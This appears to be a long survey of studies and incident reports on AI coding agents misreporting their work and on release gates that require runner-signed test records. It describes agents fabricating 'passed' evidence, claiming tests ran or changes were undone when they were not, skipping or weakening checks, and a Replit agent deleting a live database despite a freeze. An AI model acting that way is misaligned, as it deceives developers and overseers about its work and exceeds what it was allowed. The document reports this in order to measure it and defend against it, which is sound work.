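In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but the question tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent recorded specific choices as the user's and committed them to a file that other agents would treat as settled. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had added the link to the page's code and the deployment had succeeded, so its claim was a reasonable guess, but it presented the guess as a check.

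Transluce tried the rubric on 100 random sessions and rewrote it after inspecting cases the judge had marked severe. It also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels. It then used GPT-5.6 Sol to argue against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. Most of these checks were meant to remove false alarms from the severe category. Transluce checked the milder verdicts less and gives no error rate for either category.

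| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce also found severe cases of agents weakening or bypassing checks on their work in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions.

Under the same judge and rubric, the rate was six times as high for SWE-chat as for Transluce's staff. The two groups may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents differently, and the study can't separate these explanations. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, accounts for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions judged. A team would have to examine its own logs to know its rate.

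### Edits with no check afterwards

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) looked for checks that never happened, without considering what agents wrote. They used 45 sessions that Khan, who works at Intel, had with the Copilot coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided these into episodes, each running from one of Khan's messages to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and an estimated 23.4% of those ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

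Checks included compiling the code, running the changed script and opening the page in a browser. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the 3,697 checks, so a gate that counts only test runs would miss most of the checking this agent did.

The estimate depended heavily on that definition. An early version of the log-search program gave a figure of 42.1% because it missed build commands and test scripts with unusual names. Khan inspected samples of 30 episodes, and the researchers revised the program repeatedly, which lowered the figure to 25.1%. They then corrected the estimate for the program's remaining errors.

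The agent also kept to-do lists. Of 322 items that it marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. This is higher than the share of episodes without a check, partly because of timing. If an agent makes five edits, marks five items complete and then runs the tests once, up to five items count as unchecked even though the episode ends with a check. The order still matters for a gate that relies on these marks, because the items were marked complete before there was any evidence for them.

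An episode without a check isn't necessarily a false report, because the agent may have written that it hadn't tested the change, or Khan may have tested it himself outside the log. The program recorded only that a check had run, so a failed check counted the same as a successful one. The figures cover one developer and one product. Khan and Kumar K S present them as a pilot and don't claim that they hold for other teams.

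### Why 37% and 1.8% can both be right

The studies count different things:

| Study | Out of | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 breakdowns that developers objected to | The agent misreported its work | 22.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,356 claims | The claim is unsupported | 20.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports | At least one claim is unsupported | 37.2% |
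| Transluce | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Khan and Kumar K S | 893 episodes with code edits | No check after the last edit | 23.4% |

The 37% and 1.8% figures differ mostly because they count problems of different severity. Yang and colleagues counted any report with an unsupported claim, however minor. Transluce's closest figure is 34.7%, which includes the 1.8% that was flagrant or had serious consequences.

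The threshold for counting a false claim also differs. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created four to-do files alongside six existing ones and reported a total of 14. They counted this because the claim was false. Transluce's judge would probably not have flagged it unless the wrong total made the work look materially better to the user.

The unit of analysis also differs. Yang and colleagues examined one report per session, whereas Transluce's judge checked all of the agent's messages to the user for overselling, so each session had more chances to be counted. This raises Transluce's figure while its stricter threshold lowers it, so the close match between 37.2% and 34.7% is partly a coincidence.

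Even within one study, the rate of unsupported claims depends heavily on whether claims or reports are counted. About a fifth of the claims were unsupported, but more than a third of the reports contained at least one, because a typical report makes several claims. The unsupported claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. If they had been spread at random, roughly 70% of reports would have contained one.

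The figures near 35% are more relevant to a developer deciding whether to rely on an agent's "done" than the severe rate, which is better for estimating how often serious trouble occurs. A team that runs 500 sessions a week would see about nine severe cases a week at the SWE-chat rate, and about one every two weeks at the rate in Transluce's own sessions.

### Invented runs and stretched checks

Requiring the runner's output stops invented runs but not stretched ones, so how much it helps depends on which problem is more common.

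Among the admitted claims, invention looks like the smaller problem. The two types closest to it, wrong accounts of what the agent did and wrong reports of check results, together make up about 10%, and not all of those are inventions. In one case, Biome did run. In another, an agent that reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven places had built the tooltip but left it out of one.

The 69.3% can include cases where an agent called work complete without having checked anything, so it is not the share of real checks that agents stretched too far. The type that fits that description best, treating a real step or check as proof of something further, covers 16.5%.

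These cases probably make invention look rarer than it is, because a case entered the collection only if a user noticed the problem. A user will discover at the first search that an agent falsely reported a page now shows every result, but may never discover that an agent reported 240 passing tests when none ran if the code happens to work.

Tang and colleagues' second pass may have removed more of these cases. It rejected 13,778 candidates, about 36% of them because the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the log. Rejecting them was reasonable, since there was no way to confirm from the log that the work hadn't been done, but an invented test run would often look the same.

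The effect of requiring an admission is less clear. An agent shown an empty log may more readily admit that it never ran a test than that its explanation of a bug was too confident, so the requirement would favor cases where the agent made something up.

Transluce's sample avoids this problem because a session could count even if the user never complained. Under its rubric, made-up results and ticks for tests that never ran are flagrant and therefore severe. About one in twenty of the SWE-chat sessions with overselling were severe, some of them for other reasons. This too suggests that clear invention is uncommon, although the judge was told to rate doubtful cases as not severe, so some inventions may be among the milder cases. Dhuri's experiment also suggests this, since the agents whose commands Dhuri could read always ran their tests before reporting.

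The 435 randomly sampled reports could give a better answer, because their selection didn't depend on anyone challenging the report or an agent admitting an unsupported claim. But Yang and colleagues published only how many unsupported claims each report contained and did not sort them into the eleven types.

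## Incident reports from teams that use agents

The session studies show how often agents' reports are wrong, but they cover little of what happens when a release gate relies on one. The best sources on that are accounts published by teams that built a gate and found it had passed something it shouldn't have. Several of these teams sell related software, so their reports that a gate failed are more credible than their claims to have fixed it.

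### Records marked "passed" for untested features

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes the Swiss company cybiont's control system for AI-assisted development. The system, also called Nidus, keeps a project's requirements, design and test evidence in one structured file, and checks every proposed change to that file against a set of rules before saving it. Agents running Claude, Gemini and Codex models used Nidus to build Nidus itself, which is about 100,000 lines long.

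The rules require evidence for each delivered feature. During development, an agent submitted evidence records with the status "passed" for features it had never tested. Gorinevski lists 78 incidents of fabricated evidence as the reason for a new rule, but doesn't explain how anyone discovered them or how many genuine records the agents filed over the same period.

To fix this, Nidus now rejects a record unless it names a registered source, such as the system's own test gate, the CI pipeline or a human reviewer. The record must also contain a digest of the test files, which the server computes without the agent's involvement. A tool runs the tests, computes the digest and files the record in one operation. In the refund shop, an agent could use this tool to test the approval rule, but it could no longer write the result itself.

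Gorinevski states that this design assumes nobody has tampered with the central program, the test runner reports results accurately, and the people who write the rules are trustworthy. The digest identifies the test files but doesn't show how good they are, so weak tests would still produce a valid record.

No experiment in the paper tested whether the repaired system would accept a fabricated record. The closest one removed 49 elements from a test copy of the project file, one at a time, to see whether the rules would block the removals. They blocked 32. No rule protected the connections between components, so the team added one.

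The same organization used an agent to prepare designs for reprogrammable chips. A written procedure required several checks, including a simulation, before the expensive step that turns a design into a chip configuration. The agent repeatedly skipped these checks, and each failed run wasted $100 to $150 of cloud computing. Gorinevski turned the procedure into a rule that rejects a delivery if evidence for any earlier check is missing. The paper quotes the agent as saying that it optimizes "for speed over correctness", but a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

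All the Nidus deployments are inside one organization, and a Swiss patent application covers one of Nidus's mechanisms. Nobody outside that organization has yet reported whether the repair works.

### A change with nothing in it

At GitAuto, a company whose product uses AI agents to improve tests, a quality gate passed a pull request that contained no changes. Nishio explains in *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate* that GitAuto scores test files on 41 criteria, such as boundary values and error handling. If a file scores badly, the system opens a pull request and assigns an agent to improve the file.

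One such file had 100% line coverage, but its assertions checked only that the function returned something, which it always does. The agent decided there was nothing to improve and closed the task without making any changes.

The gate required that the files in the pull request have no style errors, type errors or failing tests. The pull request contained no files, so nothing ran and the gate passed it. Comparing the number of tests executed with the number expected might not have helped, because the expected number would have been zero if it was based on the changed files.

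GitAuto had created the task because of the file's low score, which contradicted this pass, but the gate didn't use that score. GitAuto now rejects an agent's first attempt if it changes nothing, and it tells agents in their instructions that full coverage doesn't make a test good. If the agent does change something, a language model scores the tests again, but only after the other checks have passed, because each scoring costs money.

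If the agent makes no changes on its second attempt either, GitAuto accepts the result. Nishio's reason is that the original low score is sometimes wrong, and the agent shouldn't loop forever. But this means a weak test file can still pass. Sending these cases to a person would settle whether the score or the agent was wrong, though it would take someone's time. Nishio gives no figures on how the new checks have performed.

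### Permits, proof files and a blank page

In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate that let a serious fault through even though it had received everything it required. Meiklejohn uses Claude to build Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during concerts. Every pull request needed a permit, a structured file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to a proof file with evidence. The CI service checked the permit.

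For three weeks, much of the effort went into the permit itself. Agents skipped, broke or worked around it nine times, and Meiklejohn approved a series of patches. One patch stopped everyone from uploading code, because each attempt refreshed the proof file and the gate then rejected the upload because a file had changed.

Eventually every pull request had a permit, backed by a proof file that pointed to passing tests. One pull request added a heart animation to the live chat. Its code broke a rule of React, the JavaScript library that draws the app's pages, but the error crashed a page only after it had finished loading. The tests checked the page while it was still loading, found the expected elements, and passed. The faulty code was in a component that wraps nearly every page, so the whole app went blank.

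Meiklejohn noticed the problem during a concert, while people were using the app. Undoing the change through a pull request would have meant waiting ten minutes for the permit gate and the CI checks, which was too long. The quickest fix was to bypass the gate and roll back three releases directly at the hosting service.

A team could keep a gate from causing this delay by agreeing in advance that restoring an earlier release needs no new evidence, because the runner has already tested that revision. A newly written repair would still need evidence, because nobody has tested it yet. Meiklejohn's account doesn't describe any change to the emergency procedure.

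The lasting fix corrected the React code and made the browser tests fail whenever a page throws an unhandled error. Better execution records wouldn't have prevented the outage, because the tests had run and passed. Meiklejohn isn't selling a testing product and is unusually frank about having played a part in approving patches that couldn't have worked.

### Large suites with a missing connection

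In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph describes a similar gap in SAM, an open-source platform for running coding agents on rented machines. The feature was meant to let a user describe a task, leave, and come back to finished work. Agents built it in eight pull requests. The CI service ran style checks, type checks and tests on every upload, and an automated reviewer read each pull request. One part of the project alone had 828 passing tests.

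In the first real trial, SAM created the task, prepared a machine and marked the task as in progress. No errors appeared in the logs. About half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first message. The system had never passed on the user's description or started work on the task.

The tests had checked each component separately, and each pull request relied on some other component to deliver the message. The specification and documentation also described the handover as already working. The repair took 629 lines across 17 files. SAM now requires every feature to have at least one test that follows the whole path from the user's request to the result. The post also advertises SAM, and Raph wrote much of it with an agent's help.

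*All Tests Pass Is a Warning Not a Clearance* gives a smaller example from April 2026. An agent had added timing measurements to three services, and all 1,297 tests passed. The reviewer felt uneasy about one service, opened its database model, and found no column for the new measurement. The service calculated the value but had nowhere to store it. The tests created new databases from the same incomplete model, and none of them tried to save the value.

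Both projects had many passing tests because their components had many tests. One more test in the right place would have been more useful than several hundred of the existing ones.

### The Replit database deletion

The best-known incident of this kind caused far more damage, but the evidence about its tests is weaker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit and posting about it daily. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

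The day before the deletion, Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and of "lying about our unit test" (quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*). After the deletion, he wrote that the agent had again claimed that the tests passed. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that he discovered the problem when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent for an explanation.

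For the false test results, these reports rely only on Lemkin's posts and screenshots of the conversation, not on output from a test runner. They don't establish whether the tests had failed, had never run, or had run without covering the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but his published replies don't mention the tests. The five main problems listed in SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* don't mention them either.

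The coverage doesn't describe a gate that checked those results. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and Lemkin found no way to enforce it. The app also used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit responded by separating development from production data, improving its restore function and planning a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its test reports more reliable.

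The agent also wrote that Lemkin couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Heise reports that the app was a demonstration and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Both sides had a commercial interest in the story. Replit was defending its product. Lemkin runs a business with a large audience, has since built more than ten applications with such tools, and recommends Replit to SaaStr's readers.

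### 547 incidents on GitHub

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on a broader collection of 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 coding-tool repositories, including Claude Code's. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which reduced the total to 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, leaving 547 incidents.

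Three of their 33 categories concern what the agent told the user:

| Category | Definition | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claiming an action or investigation without evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Producing false evidence, such as an invented terminal log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presenting flawed, unsafe or unverified work with great authority | 50 | 9.1% |

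Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" to describe what the agent wrote and make no claim about its intent. An incident can belong to several categories, so adding the three counts could count some incidents more than once. Between 86 and 189 of the incidents, or roughly 16% to 35%, involved at least one of these problems.

Only some of the cases concern tests. In one fabrication case, an agent invented a history of code changes to explain a crash it had caused. In a deception case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without touching the existing code. The model changed a configuration file anyway, then reported that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences. The change was still there, and the system failed to start.

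The counts are also less exact than they look. Al Hasan and Biswas separately classify what the agent did in each incident, and there they count 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in their main classification. They don't explain the difference. Their reviewers agreed closely on two small trial sets, but the boundaries between these categories evidently depend on how a reviewer interprets an incident.

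Collections like this can show that a failure happens and, if the report is detailed enough, how it happened, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Fifty-three fabrications would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but hardly noticeable in 10 million. Al Hasan and Biswas say their data can't be used to estimate the chance of failure on a given task. Monthly category labels roughly doubled from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but more people may simply have been using the tools or reporting problems.

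The selection also favors dramatic failures. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical in severity. That share is high partly because users are more likely to report a deleted project than a small mistake. Companies that handle their incidents privately, which are the most likely to have formal release gates, are largely missing.

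## Requiring execution records that the agent does not write

After finding "passed" records for features that agents had never tested, cybiont changed Nidus so that the tool that runs the tests also files the record. Other teams have proposed more general versions of this remedy, in which the gate ignores the agent's report and accepts only a record that the runner produced. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that stores an AI agent's statement that it has finished. The rule that ends the work never reads that statement and depends instead on the verdict of a checker that the agent can't edit.

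### What the record must contain

Suppose two of the shop's 240 tests run only on Windows, and the CI machine uses Linux. A record of a full run could contain these items:

| Item | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `pytest tests/` | The agent ran only part of the suite |
| Revision | Commit `8c41` and its digest | The result belongs to different code |
| Tests expected | 240 names | Someone deleted or renamed a test |
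| Tests executed | 238 names, no failures | The run found no tests or stopped early |
| Tests skipped | 2 names, both Windows-only | Nobody approved the skip |
| Exit code | 0 | The runner crashed after writing its results |
| Time | 10:00 to 10:12 | A 12-minute suite finished in one second |
| Environment | Digest of the machine image | The tests pass only on an unusual setup |
| Runner | Identity of the CI service | Someone else wrote the record |

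The command matters because the selected tests can pass while others fail. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI-written bug repairs that had passed a benchmark's selected tests. When the researchers ran more of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the repairs failed.

Recording the names of the tests that ran is safer than recording how many ran. If an agent deletes a refund test and adds a trivial one, the total stays at 240, but the list of names changes.

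The record also needs a way to represent an unknown result. OpenTelemetry's *Test*, part of a standard for monitoring data, defines six statuses for a test suite run: success, failure, skipped, aborted, timed out and in progress. For a single test it lists only pass and fail, which leaves no value for a test that stopped before its assertion. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes four results (pass, fail, error and unknown). It also proposes that each record list the changes that would invalidate it, including changes to the code, the requirement, the environment or the testing tool.

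### Which operation produced the result

Even a complete record of a run may not show whether the test exercised the right behavior. Gao describes a piece of evidence in five parts, which for the refund test would be:

| Part | Refund test |
|---|---|
| Source | The digest of commit `8c41` |
| Check | `test_large_refund_is_held` |
| Phase | The body of the test, after startup and setup |
| Operation | The call `refund(600, False)` |
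| Witness | The value "held", which that call returned |

If the database never starts, the run stops in the setup phase and produces no witness. In the Django flush case, the source, check and phase were all correct and the witness was real, but it came from a different operation.

A runner's normal output identifies the check and often the phase. Identifying the operation usually takes tracing or a stricter test, so few teams would do it for all 240 tests. Gao offers the five parts as a way to account for evidence and doesn't define a file format, so a gate can't simply search existing logs for them. The five parts are most useful for the few checks that protect something important, such as the approval rule.

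### Hard and soft evidence

Ng and colleagues divide evidence by whether a program can check it without trusting the agent. An event in the agent's log is hard evidence for a property if a deterministic program can accept or reject that property from the event and an outside reference, such as the repository, without access to the agent's internal state. Otherwise, the event is soft evidence, because its value depends on whether the model's text is correct.

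The agent's statement that "all 240 tests pass" is soft evidence, as is its reasoning about why the repair should work. Hard evidence includes a fresh run of the suite or a commit identifier that a program can look up. Pasted test output is soft evidence until the gate finds the original run.

Ng and colleagues describe "evidence-gated submission", in which the system around the agent accepts a task as complete only if hard evidence shows that each requirement is met. They reviewed the documentation of 12 agent systems and found something like this in two. Other systems may have such gates without documenting them, and a team can add one to its own pipeline.

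Hard evidence can still be weak, for instance if the test asserts only that `refund` returned some value. The empty-suite problem recurs at this level, since a task with no listed requirements satisfies all of them.

### From a clean run to a merge

A gate based on execution records could work as follows.

1. The CI service copies the exact revision onto a new machine that the agent can't reach. Files left over from the agent's session, such as a library that it installed by hand, can't help the tests pass. The service takes the test command and the list of expected tests from the main branch, because the agent may have edited both in its pull request.
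2. The runner executes the tests and writes the results and exit code.
3. A separate program adds the revision's digest and the other items, then signs the record. It signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The tests must not be able to read the private key. If it sits in a setting on the test machine, an agent could write a test that copies it, and then sign whatever it likes.
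4. The gate verifies the signature, compares the digest with the revision awaiting release, and compares the tests that ran with those it expected.
5. If anyone edits the code afterwards, its digest changes and the old record no longer matches. The gate needs a new run.

Koch recommends repeating the check immediately before the merge or deployment. If the gate approves a change at 10:15 and the agent pushes another commit at 10:16, a merge at 10:17 will include the untested commit unless the merge command names the approved revision.

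In simplified form, the decision is:

```python
def decide(record, revision, expected, allowed_skips):
    if not signed_by_runner(record) or record.revision != revision:
        return "unknown"
    if record.failed:
        return "block"
    accounted_for = record.passed | (record.skipped & allowed_skips)
    if record.exit_code != 0 or not expected or expected - accounted_for:
        return "unknown"
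    return "pass"
```

The test lists are sets of names. The expression `expected - accounted_for` gives the expected tests that neither passed nor were allowed to be skipped. The condition `not expected` is needed because subtracting anything from an empty set leaves an empty set. Without it, a gate that failed to load its list of expected tests would accept a run in which no tests ran.

### Four submissions for the same change

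The shop wants to release revision `8c41`. To keep the example short, assume that all 240 tests can run on the CI machine. The gate receives one of four records:

| Record | Signed by | Revision | Executed | Failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | CI service | `8c41` | 240 | 0 | pass |
| Full run before the last edit | CI service | `5f09` | 240 | 0 | unknown |
| Agent's own record | Agent | `8c41` | 240 | 0 | unknown |
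| Run that found no tests | CI service | `8c41` | 0 | 0 | unknown |

A gate that only counted failures would pass all four records. Checking signatures rejects the agent's record but not the other three, which the CI service did sign. The gate therefore also has to check the revision and the list of tests in each record.

The gate rejects the agent's record, which may be completely accurate, because nothing in it shows whether it is accurate or invented. The record can still be useful to a developer who wants to know what the agent tried. SuperLocalMemory 4.0 similarly displays unproven records with a low trust level and bars the system from learning from them.

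None of the three refused records is evidence of a fault in the refund code, so the decision is "unknown", not "block". The remedy in each case is to run the suite on `8c41`. If the run again finds no tests, someone has to repair the test setup.

Many teams can already enforce part of this requirement. One merge rule, *Release: Require Passing* (there is a copy on Chromium's code server), requires four checks, accepts them only from one app, and requires the branch to be up to date. Such a rule covers the runner's identity and the revision, but it doesn't list the expected tests. On GitHub, a skipped job could still satisfy it.

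### What a genuine record can leave out

A valid signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. The record may still omit relevant facts or contain false statements, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*.

Omission is the easier problem to overlook. An agent could rerun an unstable test until it passes and submit only the record of the passing run, which would be genuine. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a design for records of AI evaluations, addresses this by issuing a signed ticket before each run and comparing the results with a list of planned runs. A ticket without a result then shows up as a gap. The design can't detect a run made entirely outside the system.

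Some systems also link their records in a hash chain, where each record contains the digest of the one before it. Changing an old record breaks the link to the next. But someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute all the later digests. *Bounded Loops* notes that they can't alter a digest already copied to a place they don't control, so a team should regularly copy the latest digest to such a place.

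The code under test can also affect the record of its own test run. Pytest normally runs the shop's code in its own process. If the refund module calls `os._exit(0)` while pytest is loading it, the process stops with exit code 0 before any test has run. The gate above would detect this because the expected tests are missing. It would not detect code that changed pytest's list of results in memory, because the signing program would receive and sign the false list. The Django cases show that an edit can interfere with its own test without any intent to cheat.

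Running some tests from a second machine reduces this risk. The runner can send a refund request to the shop over the network and check the response, so the shop's code runs in a separate process from the program that writes the results. These tests are slower and suit whole services better than single functions.

Even a genuine execution record is weak evidence if the test expects the wrong result, such as a 5,000-dollar limit. *Bounded Loops* makes a similar point about its own mathematical guarantee, which establishes that a pass exists but not that the work should have passed.

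### Signed test results in in-toto and SLSA

Before the current proposals for agents, software suppliers had built formats for signed records so that customers could verify where a program came from and whether anyone had tampered with it.

The in-toto Attestation Framework is a specification for verifiable claims about how someone produced a piece of software. A claim of this kind is called an attestation. It has a subject, which identifies the software by digest, and a predicate, which holds the facts about it. The type of predicate determines which facts. For test results, in-toto defines six fields: the overall result, the configuration, a web link, and the names of the tests that passed, produced warnings or failed. An attestation for the refund shop might contain:

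```text
subject        commit 8c41, with its digest
type           test result
result         PASSED
configuration  the workflow file, with its digest
url            a link to the CI run
passed tests   238 names
warned tests   none
failed tests   none
```

The format has no field for skipped or expected tests. The two Windows tests are absent, as two tests that an agent had deleted would be. A gate that uses this format has to get its list of expected tests from somewhere else. It can then compare that list with the test names in the attestation to find which tests are missing.

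Xygeni's *Attestation format*, the documentation for a security product, lists the test-result format as version 0.1. It also lists an in-toto format for system events during a step such as a build, which could help confirm that a process ran. The framework as a whole is still under development.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels for how organizations produce software. Its best-known record is provenance, which identifies the builder, the inputs and the resulting package. The SLSA specification recommends a format for provenance but doesn't require it. SLSA's *Verification summary* describes a second format, for recording that someone has verified a package at a particular SLSA level. Neither record is a test result, and a package can have excellent provenance without anyone having tested it.

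The in-toto attestation connects the test results to commit `8c41`, and the SLSA provenance connects the package on the server to the same commit. A gate that verifies both can confirm that the shop is deploying the code the runner tested. SLSA (2023) describes policies that would combine provenance with other requirements, including successful test runs and two-person review.

Conforma, a tool that checks signed build records before a release, enforces such a policy. Under its *Release Policy*, a release fails if the record of the build pipeline is missing, or if the run didn't receive a repository, a revision and a name for the output. Another rule requires test data. A log from Konflux, the build system Conforma works with, shows Conforma rejecting a test image with the message "No test data found".

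That rule would have stopped a completely empty run, but it requires only that at least one task supply test data, and a team can exclude the rule. Another Conforma rule limits which GitHub workflows may sign an image. Its list of allowed workflow names is empty by default, and an empty list makes the check succeed, so any workflow name passes until a team fills in the list.

### Proof-or-Stop

Several groups adapted these ideas to coding agents in 2026. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Its system lets a task move to a state such as "tested" or "done" only when fresh evidence, tied to the current source code, satisfies the gate for that state. Otherwise, the agent has to repair the work or stop.

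The system passed all 10 test scenarios without a false "done", and it rejected all 18 kinds of altered record that the researchers tried. These results show that the gate handles the attacks its designers thought of.

The researchers then compared different ways of running an agent in a loop, in 9,240 runs. They counted how often the loop delivered work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, among runs with a planted problem:

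| Loop | Wrong work that passed visible tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, limited computing budget | 31 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| With a reviewer whose advice was optional | 14 of 1,800 | 0.8% |
| With review enforced by the gate | 2 of 1,800 | 0.1% |

The first and last rows differ by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.5. According to the Proof-or-Stop project page, the gate used almost as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as optional review, so enforcing the review added little cost.

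All three loops could run the visible tests, and the wrong work had passed them, so an accurate record of those passes would not have exposed the fault. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to making review compulsory, so the trial is better evidence for enforcing a gate than for execution records. It also used one model family and only 24 tasks, with an average of 75 runs per task in each row, so a few unusual tasks could account for many of the 31 failures.

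The team also used the system on its own project, where reviews produced 1,007 findings across 565 pieces of work. In one subset, independent review raised 93% of the findings while the author's own tests were passing. In August 2026 the team was still preparing its code for release, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

### LoopSkill and the cost of refusing

A gate that refuses everything never gives a false pass. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how close a strict system can come to refusing everything. In LoopSkill, a single program called the State Gateway controls the official status of a task. The gateway accepts an agent's report only if it matches the current task, the assignment, the exact code and several digests. A second agent reviews the work, and a final step closes the task.

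The researchers gave agents 20 bugs to repair from a public benchmark, with 30 minutes for each. They then ran hidden tests on the code, whether or not the agent had completed LoopSkill's procedure. Two runs had no valid score.

| System | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Agent with a reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached the final step. The system therefore held back 12 wrong repairs and all 7 correct ones.

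Most of the refusals had little to do with the quality of the code:

| Where the run stopped | Runs |
|---|---|
| The report or the record of the changes didn't have the required form | 8 |
| The task's identity was missing or wrong at the start | 6 |
| The system couldn't confirm the outcome of a message in time | 3 |
| The agent broke a startup or access rule | 2 |

The agents had to copy identifiers between systems, choose among several digests and fill in strict forms, and a small mistake could block a correct repair. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should fill in these values, leaving the model to do the programming. In the refund example, the CI service can compute the digest of `8c41` itself, so the agent doesn't need to supply it.

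The comparison is too small to establish how much LoopSkill harms the repairs. Among the 18 tasks with valid scores for both systems, the agent with a reviewer succeeded on four where LoopSkill failed, the reverse never happened, and the other 14 were ties (p = 0.125). LoopSkill also lost to the ordinary agent on six tasks and beat it on none (p = 0.031). The researchers had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, and they treat these figures as exploratory. Thirty minutes is also a short time for a system meant for long projects, where recovering from an interruption might matter more.

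The study also doesn't establish that the strictness improved safety. Zhao and colleagues document refused reports, but they didn't submit a known number of invalid ones and count how many were accepted. The evidence of the strictness's drawback is clearer, because no runs completed and a team using this version would have had nothing to release.

### Five pull requests at MewDesign

A team that makes an AI design product has used a less demanding version in daily work. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Loop Engineering*, which shares its name with Anthropic's guide but is unrelated to it. Their evidence record has six parts: the claim, the artifact, its version, the verifier, the result and the time. A task may close only if every required claim has a passing record for the current version:

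```text
for every required claim q there is a record e such that
    e.claim = q,  e.version = current version,  e.result = pass
```

The team distinguishes between kinds of evidence. Its deployment system once accepted a request before the running program had changed, so the team no longer treats an accepted request as proof of deployment. It also requires the identity of the running program and a health check.

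Pang and colleagues examined 50 stored records from 26 work items. For five pull requests, the system had tied approval for a test release to one exact commit. Three went on to a test release, with evidence from the running program, and two stopped before the merge. In one case, a new commit arrived after approval, so the system cancelled the approval and the earlier evidence and blocked reuse of the old CI results.

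Real work therefore passed this gate, which never happened in LoopSkill's runs. But five pull requests are too few to estimate the gate's error rate, and the study had no comparison group. Some of the rules exist only as written instructions to the agents. A person still controls every production release.

### Proposals without a trial

Kainan and Hershman, of the software-distribution company JFrog, propose a signed record of the agent's whole session, called Agentic Process Evidence. It uses the in-toto format, with the finished commit as its subject. It identifies the agent software, an accountable owner and when the work took place, and can cite the session logs by digest. Someone who finds a fault in the refund function could use the commit to retrieve the session that produced it, including the test commands and their output.

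This would make it easier to investigate an unsupported claim, but it doesn't replace a test record. The statement's result field shows how the process ended, for example "COMPLETED", and a completed session may have run no tests. The agent must also have no access to the logs. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of a July 2026 security incident in which investigators found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

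Three proposals have not yet been shown to benefit a team. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of their proposal but don't report using them in operation. Koch's design has software tests that check its rules against prepared scenarios, but no trial in production. Ng and colleagues base their case for evidence gates on past incidents and a review of existing systems, but did not test a gate of their own.

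### Cost and delay

The main ongoing burden is the machine time needed to repeat tests that the agent may already have run. Suppose a clean run of the shop's suite takes 15 minutes, including three to prepare the machine. Running it once per change takes five machine hours a week for a team that merges 20 changes a week, and 100 hours for a team that merges 400. If reviewers ask for two corrections per change and each correction voids the record, the suite has to run three times per change, and the larger total rises to 300 hours.

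Machine time often costs little, but waiting for test runs may slow the team down. The team can let the agent run a few relevant tests while it works and require a full record only for the revision that will be merged. It can also limit which file changes void a record. BeforeDone, a small tool for OpenAI's Codex, computes a fingerprint of only the files that the team has declared relevant. If one of them changes, the earlier pass becomes "inconclusive" and Codex gets one more turn to repair the problem. Edits to other files don't require a new run.

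The saving depends on an accurate list of files. If the shop keeps its 500-dollar limit in a settings file that nobody has listed, the old pass still counts after the limit changes. Koch would test more when it isn't fully known what a test depends on, especially for risky changes. Rerunning every test wastes some time but doesn't require a list.

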